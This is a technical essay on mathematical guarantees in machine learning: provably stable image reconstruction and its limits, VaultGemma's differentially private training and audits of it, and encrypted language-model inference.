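Formal verification guarantees that a fixed network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Randomised smoothing guarantees, with a stated confidence over the noise, that a classifier's answer stays the same within a certain distance of one input. Neither requires i.i.d. data, but verification assumes that the tool is sound and that rounding errors don't invalidate the result. A proof can take from seconds to hours, and some never finish. Smoothing takes hundreds of runs or more per input, and both methods often reduce accuracy. Anyone who has the network can repeat a verification, while smoothing requires only permission to run the network on noisy inputs. Users can check a counterexample with a single run, but most have to trust the tool that produced a claimed proof. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require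 tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

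## Image reconstruction: accurate networks that no algorithm can find

A verification tool starts from an already trained network. For some tasks, however, mathematicians can prove that an accurate network exists but that no training program can find it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved this in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* for a calculation that turns a medical scanner's measurements into a picture. Kutyniok uses such results to argue that truly reliable AI may need a different type of computer.

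### Filling in missing measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly each of many wave patterns occurs in a slice of the body, and a computer calculates the picture from these measurements. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 65,536 measurements to determine fully. The patient has to lie still in the meantime, so a faster scan might collect only a third of them. The task is then to recover the picture x from

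y = Ax + e,

where y is the list of measurements, the matrix A describes the scanner and e is noise. With fewer measurements than pixels, infinitely many pictures fit even if there is no noise. As *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains, the computer therefore needs some prior assumption about what pictures look like.

A common assumption is sparsity. Most pictures are combinations of relatively few wavelets, which are simple patterns of different sizes and positions. If x lists the amount of each wavelet, most of its entries are close to zero. One version of a method called the lasso picks the x that minimises

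λ·‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂.

The first term adds up the sizes of the entries, which favours sparse solutions. The second measures how badly x fits the measurements, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what pictures look like, and can often produce a good picture from fewer measurements.

### Six unstable networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks in three ways. They searched for tiny changes to a scan that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. They added small but visible details, such as playing-card symbols, to see whether the networks would reproduce them. They also gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the picture. Two of the networks were for computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays. A dash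 marks a combination that the main article does not report.

| Network | Tiny changes | Small details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI (heart) | severe errors | kept | better picture |
| AUTOMAP (brain) | severe errors | kept | cannot use them |
| MRI-VN (knee) | severe errors | partly lost | no improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | clear errors | – | worse picture |
| Ell 50 (CT, trained on ellipses) | – | lost | much worse picture |
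| DAGAN (brain) | – | blurred | worse picture |

Methods based on sparsity coped with the same tiny changes, so the measurements still contained enough information for a good picture.

The tiny changes were deliberately chosen as worst cases. When the team added random noise to one of them, the false detail remained, which suggests that ordinary noise could occasionally cause such an error too. Antun and colleagues do not know how often this would happen and acknowledge that large trials might show it to be rare.

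Networks also make such mistakes when nobody searches for a worst case. Colbrook's talk *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reproduces examples from a 2020 competition in which radiologists judged reconstructed brain scans. One network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because of surgical staples, and some networks turned an abnormality into normal-looking tissue. The three example images each scored at least 0.938 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the full scan, so an error bound on that score would not have ruled out these mistakes.

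According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that older methods based on sparsity are also sensitive to small changes, and that networks are more robust. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* recommends similar caution with both kinds of method. So it isn't settled that networks are worse, but neither kind is safe just because its pictures usually look right.

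### K digits, K − 1 digits, K − 2 digits

Better training might seem to be the obvious remedy. Colbrook and colleagues show that it cannot always work, using networks meant to solve the lasso problem or one of two close relatives. For any finite list of measurements, there is a network that returns an exact solution for each of them. This part is not surprising, since a ReLU network can fit any finite list of examples. But for every whole number K of at least 3, there is also an infinite class of problems for which all of the following hold:

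- No training program can always produce a network that is correct to K decimal digits. A program that uses random numbers cannot do so with a probability above one half either.
- Some program always produces a network correct to K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- Some program produces a network correct to K − 2 digits from a single training example.

The problems are well-conditioned, so they have none of the usual signs that a calculation will magnify small errors. The result applies to every network architecture.

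### A tie that no program can detect

The difficulty is that a computer can access A and y only to finite precision. The training data in the theorem contain approximations of A and y with errors below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but a program must stop after reading finitely many of them.

Suppose, for example, that there are two unknowns and one measurement, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are both very close to 1, and λ is ½. If a₁ is larger, the lasso solution is almost exactly (1, 0), because x₁ can fit the measurement with a slightly smaller value than x₂ would need. If a₂ is larger, the solution is almost exactly (0, 1). If they are equal, every mixture of the two is a solution.

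Suppose a program reads 1.000… for both numbers. It has to stop reading eventually, because the numbers may be equal, but the unread digits could still make either number larger. The two possible solutions are 1.41 apart, so any answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Choosing between them at random works only half the time.

With ties ruled out, the program will always find a difference if it keeps reading, but nobody can say in advance how many digits it will need. If an error of 0.71 is acceptable, it can answer (½, ½) without comparing the numbers. Colbrook and colleagues construct classes in which these three situations occur at K, K − 1 and K − 2 digits of accuracy, respectively.

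Training a network does not avoid this difficulty, because running an accurate network would solve the lasso problem to the same accuracy. The training data include solutions only to the problems with rounded numbers, and these solutions may be far from those of the true problems.

The team also ran an experiment with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training examples. For a class in which no algorithm can find a network that gets the first decimal digit right, two kinds of network had errors of 0.30 and 0.26. Improving the precision of the data from about one part in a thousand to one in a billion did not reduce these errors. For a class in which the sixth digit is the one no algorithm can get right, the errors were 3 millionths and 1.5 millionths, which would hardly matter in a medical image.

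### When a stable network can be computed

Some scans do not allow a reconstruction that is both accurate and stable. Suppose two brain images differ by a tumour and are a distance of 10 apart, but their measurements are less than 0.1 apart. If a network reconstructs both images to within 0.1, a measurement error of less than 0.1 can change its output by at least 9.8. A network whose output changes by less than that must reconstruct at least one of the images with an error above 0.1.

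Stable and accurate reconstruction therefore requires that different images produce clearly different measurements. Colbrook and colleagues ask for this only among images that are sparse at each wavelet size. For any two such images x and x′, the condition implies that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ C·‖A(x − x′)‖,

with a constant C that is not too large. A suitable random choice of measurements satisfies the condition with high probability. The number needed is roughly proportional to the number of wavelets in the image, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

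Under this condition, an algorithm can construct networks called FIRENETs by calculating their weights from A instead of learning them from example scans. Leaving out constants, the error is at most δ + e^(−n), where δ covers the noise and how far the image is from being sparse, and the number of layers is proportional to n. The bound holds for every image and every disturbance within the stated limits, without an i.i.d. assumption.

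The search that had ruined AUTOMAP's images found no comparable failure in a FIRENET. A failed attack proves little by Szyller's standard, but a theorem about FIRENETs also covers the attacks that nobody tried. Ordinary training did less well in a related test. A network trained on noisy measurements of ellipses was stable but erased a line of small text added to the image, while the same architecture trained without noise was accurate but unstable.

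*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) describes a similar paradox in classification. For many simple problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces one that is inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

### Turing machines and exact real numbers

*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) studies the question using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. Turing machines have unlimited time and memory, but they can handle real numbers only through approximations. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any requested precision.

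No program can always decide whether two computable numbers are equal. For any computer program P, let t be 2^(−k) if P stops after k steps, and 0 if it runs for ever. We can calculate t to any precision by running P for long enough. But deciding whether t is exactly 0 would tell us whether P ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine that for every P. The lasso example needs the same kind of comparison.

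Boche and colleagues prove that no computable function stays within 1/4 of the correct basis pursuit solution for all scanners A up to a certain size and all measurements y of length at most 1. Basis pursuit looks for the sparsest solution within a given error tolerance, using ‖x‖₁ as its measure of sparsity. For the lasso, the same result holds with 1/8 instead of 1/4. The theorem applies to any reconstruction method, including neural networks.

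The Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer from 1989, stores exact real numbers and compares two of them in a single step. Given exact inputs, it can therefore detect ties, and Boche, Fono and Kutyniok have shown that it can solve these reconstruction problems. If it receives only approximations of A and y, the impossibility result still applies. The theorem of Colbrook and colleagues holds even for a machine that can solve Turing's halting problem, because the information it needs is in digits it has not read.

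Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove in *Computability of Optimizers* that no algorithm can always find, even approximately, the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network. But they note that the result concerns the weights, and a network with quite different weights may compute nearly the same function. The apple packer needs a network with low risk, whatever its weights are, so the result doesn't show that such a network can't be found.

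### A spike between the samples

Even with exact arithmetic, learning can require too many examples. In 2021, Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender proved that some functions that a small network can represent well take an enormous number of examples to learn to uniform accuracy, meaning with a small error at every input.

For example, suppose a function has ten inputs between 0 and 1. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives ten billion boxes. A network with 31 ReLU neurons can produce a spike of height 1 inside any one box and zero everywhere else. If a learner samples the function in a billion boxes and finds zero each time, the function could still be zero everywhere or have a spike in one of the other nine billion. Any guess is off by at least ½ somewhere for one of these possibilities. Using earlier values to choose later sample points doesn't help, since they are all zero.

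Grohs and Voigtlaender state this as a gap between two rates. Suppose networks with n weights can approximate a function of d inputs with an error that shrinks like n^(−α). The worst-case error of any program that approximates such functions from m samples shrinks no faster than about m^(−1/d), however large α is. With ten inputs and α = 1, halving the error takes twice as many weights but about a thousand times as many samples.

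A learner that answers "zero everywhere" is wrong on at most one ten-billionth of the inputs, so an ordinary bound on its average error would be excellent. Uniform accuracy is much more demanding and closer to what formal verification provides, though a verification tool has the advantage of access to the network's weights as well as its answers.

### From the worst case to a hospital

These theorems concern the worst case over large classes of problems. Boche and colleagues require one algorithm to work for every possible scanner, but a hospital only needs one that works for its own. They acknowledge that a suitable algorithm may exist for a fixed scanner, and that their result may be unrelated to the instabilities of today's networks. Colbrook and colleagues find that the conditions for stable networks typically hold in MRI. Non-computability therefore seems unlikely to explain why AUTOMAP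 failed. A more direct explanation is that nothing in its training kept it within the limits of what the measurements can distinguish.

The lasso example also raises a doubt about using the exact solution as the standard of accuracy. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two places where a bright spot could be, and a₂ exceeds a₁ by one part in a trillion. For practical purposes, the two candidate pictures fit the measurement equally well and are equally sparse. A perfect solver would return the second because of that tiny difference in the scanner's matrix, which has nothing to do with the patient. A doctor would gain more from another measurement than from the exact solution.

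In lecture slides from 2024, Kutyniok grants that people can solve non-computable problems in practice if limited precision is enough, but without a guarantee of correctness. This is right for guarantees that cover every input, but a test-set bound is still possible, because it holds regardless of how someone found the network. A hospital could test a reconstruction network on several thousand fully measured scans and bound the rate at which it hides or invents a lesion, though rare lesions would require many more scans.

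### Would analogue hardware help?

Kutyniok concludes from these theorems that truly reliable AI might require analogue hardware in addition to digital computers. She mentions quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, and models both as Blum–Shub–Smale machines.

The weak point is the exact input, because a physical voltage is never exactly 1 and no scanner delivers exact measurements. Noise limits an analogue circuit to a few reliable digits, usually far fewer than the sixteen or so of ordinary digital arithmetic. In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under fairly general assumptions, even very small amounts of noise reduce idealised analogue computers to the power of finite automata, which are weaker than Turing machines. Standard quantum computers can't compute more than a Turing machine either, because a Turing machine can simulate them given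 enough time.

Analogue chips may still be worth building to save energy, a benefit Kutyniok also mentions. But the theorem about exact real numbers doesn't show that a physical chip would reconstruct images more reliably, and the corresponding theorem about approximate inputs suggests that it would face the same barrier.

### The terms of a computability result

A non-computability theorem guarantees that no algorithm can reach a stated accuracy on every problem in a class when the inputs are known only approximately. It does not establish how common the difficult problems are. The guarantee for a FIRENET limits the error of one network on every nearly sparse image, provided that the noise is limited and the scanner's measurements differ enough between such images. Its main drawback is that the scanner must collect enough suitably chosen measurements. Mathematicians can check both proofs,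 and anyone with the scanner's matrix can rebuild the network. The assumptions are much harder to check, because testing a large matrix for the required property is generally infeasible and nobody knows for certain how sparse a patient's image is before reconstructing it.

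## VaultGemma: a language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single passage of the training text can have influenced it. The guarantee holds whatever the text was and however it was collected, so it avoids the assumptions about data that weaken most error bounds. It doesn't cover whether the model's answers are correct.

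### Randomised response

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a firm's employees have stolen from it. Each employee privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A thief then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest employee with probability 1/4, so a "yes" is only weak evidence against anyone.

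The researcher can still estimate how many employees have stolen. If their share is p, the expected share of yeses is 1/4 + p/2, so 30 per cent yeses give an estimate of 10 per cent. With 1,000 employees, the standard error of this estimate is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if everyone told the truth. Getting the same precision with the coins takes about nine times as many people.

Differential privacy generalises this idea. Lampert and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

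P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in O) + δ.

In the survey, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of any reply by at most a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Here δ is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit set by ε. It is unrelated to the confidence parameter δ of an error bound.

### From one count to a national census

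Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, together with a simple way to achieve it. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1. The hospital adds random noise z to the count, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|). If the true count differed by 1, the noise needed to produce the published number would also differ by 1, and its density would change by at most a factor of e^ε. The published number is therefore ε-differentially private.

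The proof works for every hospital and every disease, whatever an attacker already knows about the patients. It depends only on the most that one patient can change the count and on the distribution of the noise, which the hospital controls. The apple packer had no control over next week's apples. This difference in control is the main reason privacy proofs for large networks were achievable while useful error bounds were so hard to get.

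Two further properties make it possible to build large systems from such steps. According to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), differential privacy is closed under post-processing, so nothing anyone does with a private output can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data. Private steps also compose, and under the simplest theorem their ε values add up. Under a stronger theorem from 2010, which allows a small δ, the total ε grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so taking a hundred times as many steps raises it about tenfold. The total grows more slowly because when one step's output makes a dataset look more likely, the next step's output often makes it look less likely.

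The largest public test of differential privacy was the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had found that it could reconstruct individual records from its published 2010 tables and, by matching them with commercial data, confirm the identity of about 17 per cent of the population. It therefore added noise to most of its 2020 tables, though it published the states' total populations without noise. For the tables used to draw electoral districts, the total ε was 19.61, of which 17.14 covered the data on persons. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, that bound alone gives an individual very little protection. It is a worst case that adds up the losses from a huge number of published figures, so a realistic attacker would probably learn much less, but nobody has proven how much less.

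In March 2025, the US standards institute NIST published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. They list ε as one of several factors, along with others such as what counts as a record, whether the software is correct and who has access to the original data. All of these matter for VaultGemma.

### Private gradient descent

A language model has no single count to which its developers could add noise. Instead, they add it to every step of training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, the model's technical report, describe how they did this. The training text has 13 trillion tokens, which they cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. The program then repeats four steps 100,000 times:

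1. Sampling: it puts each sequence into the batch independently with a probability of about 1 in 25,000. The expected batch has 517,989 sequences.
2. Clipping: it computes a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch, which is the change to the parameters that would most quickly improve the model's predictions for that sequence. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shortens it to C.
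3. Noise: it adds up the clipped gradients and adds an independent normal random number to each of the sum's billion entries. The standard deviation is 0.614 times C.
4. Update: it divides the result by the batch size and uses it to change the parameters.

Clipping ensures that one sequence can change the sum by at most C, just as one patient can change the count by at most 1. Without it, an unusual sequence's gradient could be large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

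The noise in a single entry is small, but over a billion entries it adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as C. The sum of a thousand clipped gradients is at most 1,000 times C, even if they all point the same way, so it would be lost in the noise. The sum of half a million gradients that roughly agree can be large enough to detect. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without privacy. VaultGemma's training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

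The last task is to account for the privacy loss. For each step, this is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with a given sequence in the training data and its probability without it. The loss depends on the noise, so it has a probability distribution. Most steps leave the sequence out of the batch, and an attacker doesn't know which ones include it, which makes the loss much smaller. The accounting program combines the distributions for all 100,000 steps and finds values of ε and δ that hold for the whole training run. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, per sequence of 1,024 tokens.

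This calculation does not depend on the network's architecture or on what the text contains. It would be equally valid if training had produced a useless model.

### What VaultGemma lost

VaultGemma is clearly worse than a recent ordinary model of its size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average factual accuracy of text the models generated.

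| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy, text about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Factual accuracy, text about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and McKenna estimate the loss at about five years of progress. Some of it may have causes other than differential privacy, since VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2 series.

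The large loss on trivia is expected given the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model essentially doesn't know it. The guarantee applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and the birthplace of a minor poet. Kalai and colleagues tied the rate of false answers to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, and private training makes those facts hard to learn.

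When Google released VaultGemma, it was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits VaultGemma's team with the first such model of a billion parameters. Researchers were still using it as their test case in September 2026, which suggests nobody has released a larger one, though a company could have trained one for its own use.

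### What an epsilon of 2 protects

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular sequence was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can change his odds by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. If he was 50 per cent sure beforehand, he can become at most 88 per cent sure, and if he was 1 per cent sure, he can reach about 7 per cent. These limits are for the worst possible sequence and the best possible attack, so most sequences are probably much safer.

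The limit is for one sequence, but a person may appear in many. If ten sequences mention somebody's illness, removing each one may change the odds by another factor of 7.4, so the total limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The allowance δ also grows, to about 0.8 per cent. With thirteen sequences, it exceeds 100 per cent, and the two published numbers no longer guarantee anything. A direct analysis of the algorithm would give a better limit for groups, but Google has published its guarantee only for single sequences. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that a guarantee per user would be better where developers know which data belong to whom. Developers usually don't know this for text from the web.

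Repetition weakens the guarantee even for a single document. Each copy of a document counts as a separate record, and the training mixture could include up to seven copies, although most sources supplied fewer than three. For a short document with seven copies, the limit on the odds is therefore e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

Google's test for memorisation did not reveal this weakness. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of them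 exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which is about twice as large and has a similar training recipe. The passages included strings of random-looking characters, which a model could hardly guess.

Diwan and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the proof, because the guarantee was never meant to protect text that occurs many times. It also isn't necessarily a serious breach of privacy, since much of the text that people copy is public. But a private email would have the same weak protection if somebody forwarded it to a large mailing list and it then appeared on several websites.

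Lampert and Zakerinia describe a program that publishes one randomly chosen record in full with probability nδ, where n is the number of records, and otherwise publishes nothing. Each record has a chance of only δ of appearing, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 12.7 billion sequences and VaultGemma's δ, nδ is about 1.4, so a program could publish a whole sequence every time it ran and still meet the published limits. VaultGemma's training doesn't work like this. When an extreme draw of normal noise breaks the limit of 7.4, it usually does so only slightly. But a reader has to know the algorithm to see this, because ε and δ alone don't rule out the worse program.

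### Audits and faulty code

A proof that an algorithm is private applies to a program only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Typical mistakes are to clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, or to add too little noise. A subtler mistake is to shuffle the data and go through it in order, but calculate the privacy loss as if each batch were an independent random sample. Sinha and McKenna mention that their team started with uniform batches and then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents the open software library used for VaultGemma, which other developers can use instead of writing these steps themselves.

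An audit can catch such errors. The auditor trains a model many times, half the time with a certain example and half without, and tests whether she can tell the two groups apart. Suppose her test flags 80 per cent of the models trained with the example and 5 per cent of the others. The ratio of these rates is 16, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 16, or about 2.8. A developer who claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong, although the auditor also has to allow for chance in her percentages. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published program with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true value was at least 2.79.

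An audit can disprove a privacy claim but cannot prove one, as Szyller argues of failed attacks in general. Retraining a model of VaultGemma's size thousands of times is infeasible, so auditors have to plant many test examples in a single training run.

Many developers skip private pretraining and apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to sensitive data. This takes far less computation, but the guarantee doesn't cover the original training text. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked models adapted in this way. They measured how often the attack rated a random example from the private data as more likely to be in that data than a random example from outside it, so guessing scores 50 per cent. With ε = 8, the average score was 78 per cent for private data that resembled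 the pretraining text and 73 per cent for data that didn't. Direct overlap with the pretraining text made almost no further difference.

These figures are compatible with the guarantee, because an ε of 8 allows a score of over 99.9 per cent. The results for ε = 0.1 are harder to explain. If the examples in the private data are chosen at random, no attack should score above about 52.5 per cent on average, but one reached 80 per cent on a set of computer code. A simpler attack on the same models scored between 50 and 52 per cent. Either the training didn't meet its stated guarantee, or the stronger attack used information from another source. That attack compared the target with a second model trained on another part of the same data. If that part included the examples outside the target's training set, the attack could have used the second model to identify them. Until the cause is known,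 the high scores at ε = 0.1 are poor evidence that differential privacy fails in practice.

### From privacy to an error bound

A model that depends very little on any one example cannot have memorised its training set, so its error on new data should be similar to its training error. This can be made exact for any loss between 0 and 1. Take a training example x and replace it with a fresh one from the same distribution. The model trained on the altered set has never seen x, so its expected loss on x is its risk. By the definition of differential privacy, this is at most e^ε times the expected loss on x of the original model, plus δ. Averaging over all the training examples gives

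expected risk ≤ e^ε · expected training error + δ.

The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + δ, as given in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). With ε = 2, this is 639 percentage points, and limiting the gap to 5 points requires an ε of about 0.05. For δ = 0, a sharper calculation gives a limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), because the definition also limits how often the loss can be low. This is 76 points for ε = 2, and a 5-point limit requires an ε of about 0.1. Either way, VaultGemma's level of privacy is far too weak to give a useful limit on the gap.

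The first inequality is more useful when the training error is very low. A classifier with ε = 2 and an expected training error of 1 per cent has an expected risk of at most 7.4 per cent. But once the training error passes 13.5 per cent, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, and a language model's best guess for the next token is wrong much more often than that. The bound is even weaker for VaultGemma, because its guarantee compares training with and without a sequence. Replacing one sequence with another means removing one and adding one, which raises the factor multiplying the training error from 7.4 to 55.

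These limits apply to averages over many possible training sets. Dwork and colleagues also proved limits that hold with high probability for the set actually drawn, and Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the best possible form of that result. The result is probably most useful in testing. If whoever maintains a heavily reused test set, such as ImageNet's, adds noise to every score, the researchers' choices are themselves differentially private and cannot fit the test set too closely. Using fresh data for each of m questions takes an amount of data proportional to m. With noisy answers, the amount grows only as √m, apart from logarithmic factors, so ten thousand questions need roughly a hundred times as much data as one question, rather than ten thousand times as much.

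### Lampert and Zakerinia's improvement

Lampert and Zakerinia's paper, first released in May 2026, strengthens the link between privacy and generalisation. It uses a quantity called max-information (κ). Suppose an event would have probability p if the model and the dataset were independent. If the model was trained on the dataset, the event's probability is at most e^κ · p + β, where β is a small allowance chosen in advance.

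We can apply this to the event that the risk exceeds the training error by t or more. For a model independent of the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this event to e^(−2nt²). Training on the data multiplies that limit by at most e^κ, so the bound is useful only if κ is smaller than 2nt². In 2015, Dwork and colleagues showed that κ is at most about nε²/2 for δ = 0, which limits the gap between risk and training error to about ε/2. The new theorem reduces the main term to nε²/8, which lowers the limit on the gap to about ε/4. With a large training set, an ε of 0.2 now guarantees a gap of at most about 5 points, which required an ε of 0.1 under the older theorem. For ε = 2, the limit falls from 100 points to 50.

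More importantly, the theorem also covers positive values of δ. Gaussian noise never achieves δ = 0, so the older result did not apply to private gradient descent as people use it. The new theorem requires β to be at least nδ. Lampert and Zakerinia show that this condition is unavoidable, using the program that occasionally publishes a whole record. For VaultGemma, nδ is about 1.4, but β has to be below 1, so the theorem gives no bound. A separate theorem in the paper uses the details of the training algorithm instead of ε and δ, but both theorems lead to error bounds only for losses with an upper limit.

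In their experiments, Lampert and Zakerinia instead used private training to learn the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound from the same data that the bound uses. Dziugaite and Roy had proposed this for δ = 0 in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. The final network need not be private. The error bound fell from 32 to 29 per cent for a network that classifies handwritten digits, and from 91 to 84 per cent for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

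### The terms of a differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the distribution of a training program's outputs. The guarantee holds for any data, provided the program samples, clips and adds noise correctly. It doesn't protect what users type into the finished model, which is a task for encryption. Training with differential privacy takes more computing and makes the model less accurate, and VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Anyone can repeat the privacy accounting from the published settings in seconds or minutes. To confirm that Google trained the model with those settings, an outsider would need the code, the data and a record of the training run, and Google has not released the data.

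## Encrypted and verifiable inference: what cryptography proves

Differential privacy protects the people in a model's training data, but not a patient who types her symptoms into a model on somebody else's server. The company can read what she sends, and she cannot tell whether it ran the model it advertises. Cryptography can address both problems. In 2016, CryptoNets classified handwritten digits without decrypting them, and in 2024, zkLLM proved that a particular language model had produced a given output. Both guarantees hold for any input, but neither limits how often the model is wrong.

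### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The client encrypts the input and keeps the key, the server runs the network on the encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the result.

In a toy version, the key is s = 321 and only the last six digits of every result count. To encrypt a number m, the client picks a random number a and a small random error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

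b = a·s + 1,000·m + e.

With a = 4,567 and e = 4, the number 3 becomes (4,567, 469,011). With a = 2,345 and e = −2, the number 5 becomes (2,345, 757,743). The server adds the two pairs and gets (6,912, 226,754). The client subtracts 6,912 · 321 from the second number, again keeping six digits, and is left with 8,002. She rounds this to 8,000 and reads the answer, 8.

The noise e protects the key. Without the noise, a server that knew a few of the messages could find the key by solving linear equations. A key of one number is still easy to guess, so real schemes use keys made of thousands of numbers. Finding such a key from noisy equations is called learning with errors. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser says in her Strachey Lecture *Privacy, Verification, Robustness* (2025) that the best known method takes time exponential in the number of unknowns, even on a quantum computer.

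Multiplying two encrypted numbers makes the noise grow faster. The values hidden in the two pairs are 3,004 and 4,998. Their product divided by 1,000 is about 15,014, which rounds to 15,000 and so correctly decodes to 15, but the error has grown from 4 and 2 to 14. (Real schemes use a far larger modulus, so that the product fits, and an extra key that lets the server multiply without knowing s.) Once the error exceeds 500, the client reads the wrong number. Before that happens, the server can reduce the noise by bootstrapping, a slow process that runs the decryption procedure under encryption.

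A server can easily compute a layer's weighted sums on encrypted inputs, because it has the weights and only needs to multiply encrypted numbers by ordinary ones and add. A ReLU is hard to compute because it depends on whether an encrypted number is negative. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with squaring, which takes one multiplication. The network classified MNIST digits with 99 per cent accuracy, at about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. It reached that rate by processing 4,096 pictures together in about four minutes, and a single picture would have taken just as long. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) cut the waiting time more than tenfold.

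### Encrypted language models

Language models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace each of these with a polynomial that is accurate over a chosen interval. The degree guaranteed to achieve a given accuracy grows in proportion to the interval's length, so a few unusually large values slow the whole calculation. They choose the intervals from sample texts and add a safety margin, but acknowledge that samples cannot guarantee that every prompt will stay inside. Outside its interval, a polynomial can be far from the function it replaces, so an encrypted model could fail on a prompt that the ordinary model handles well.

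In March 2025, Goldwasser said that homomorphic encryption could handle linear and logistic regression but was "obviously not there" for large language models. By September 2026, Fan and colleagues could run Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. An earlier method, adapted to the same model, took 1,652 seconds. Without encryption, the same processor takes well under a second.

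Encrypted numbers also take up far more space. At the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), which meet the usual 128-bit security standard, one full-size ciphertext is two lists of 65,536 numbers, and each number is 1,763 bits long. That is 29 megabytes for 32,768 values, or about 880 bytes for a value that normally takes two bytes. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several graphics processors. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a different encryption scheme that evaluates the non-linear functions with lookup tables.

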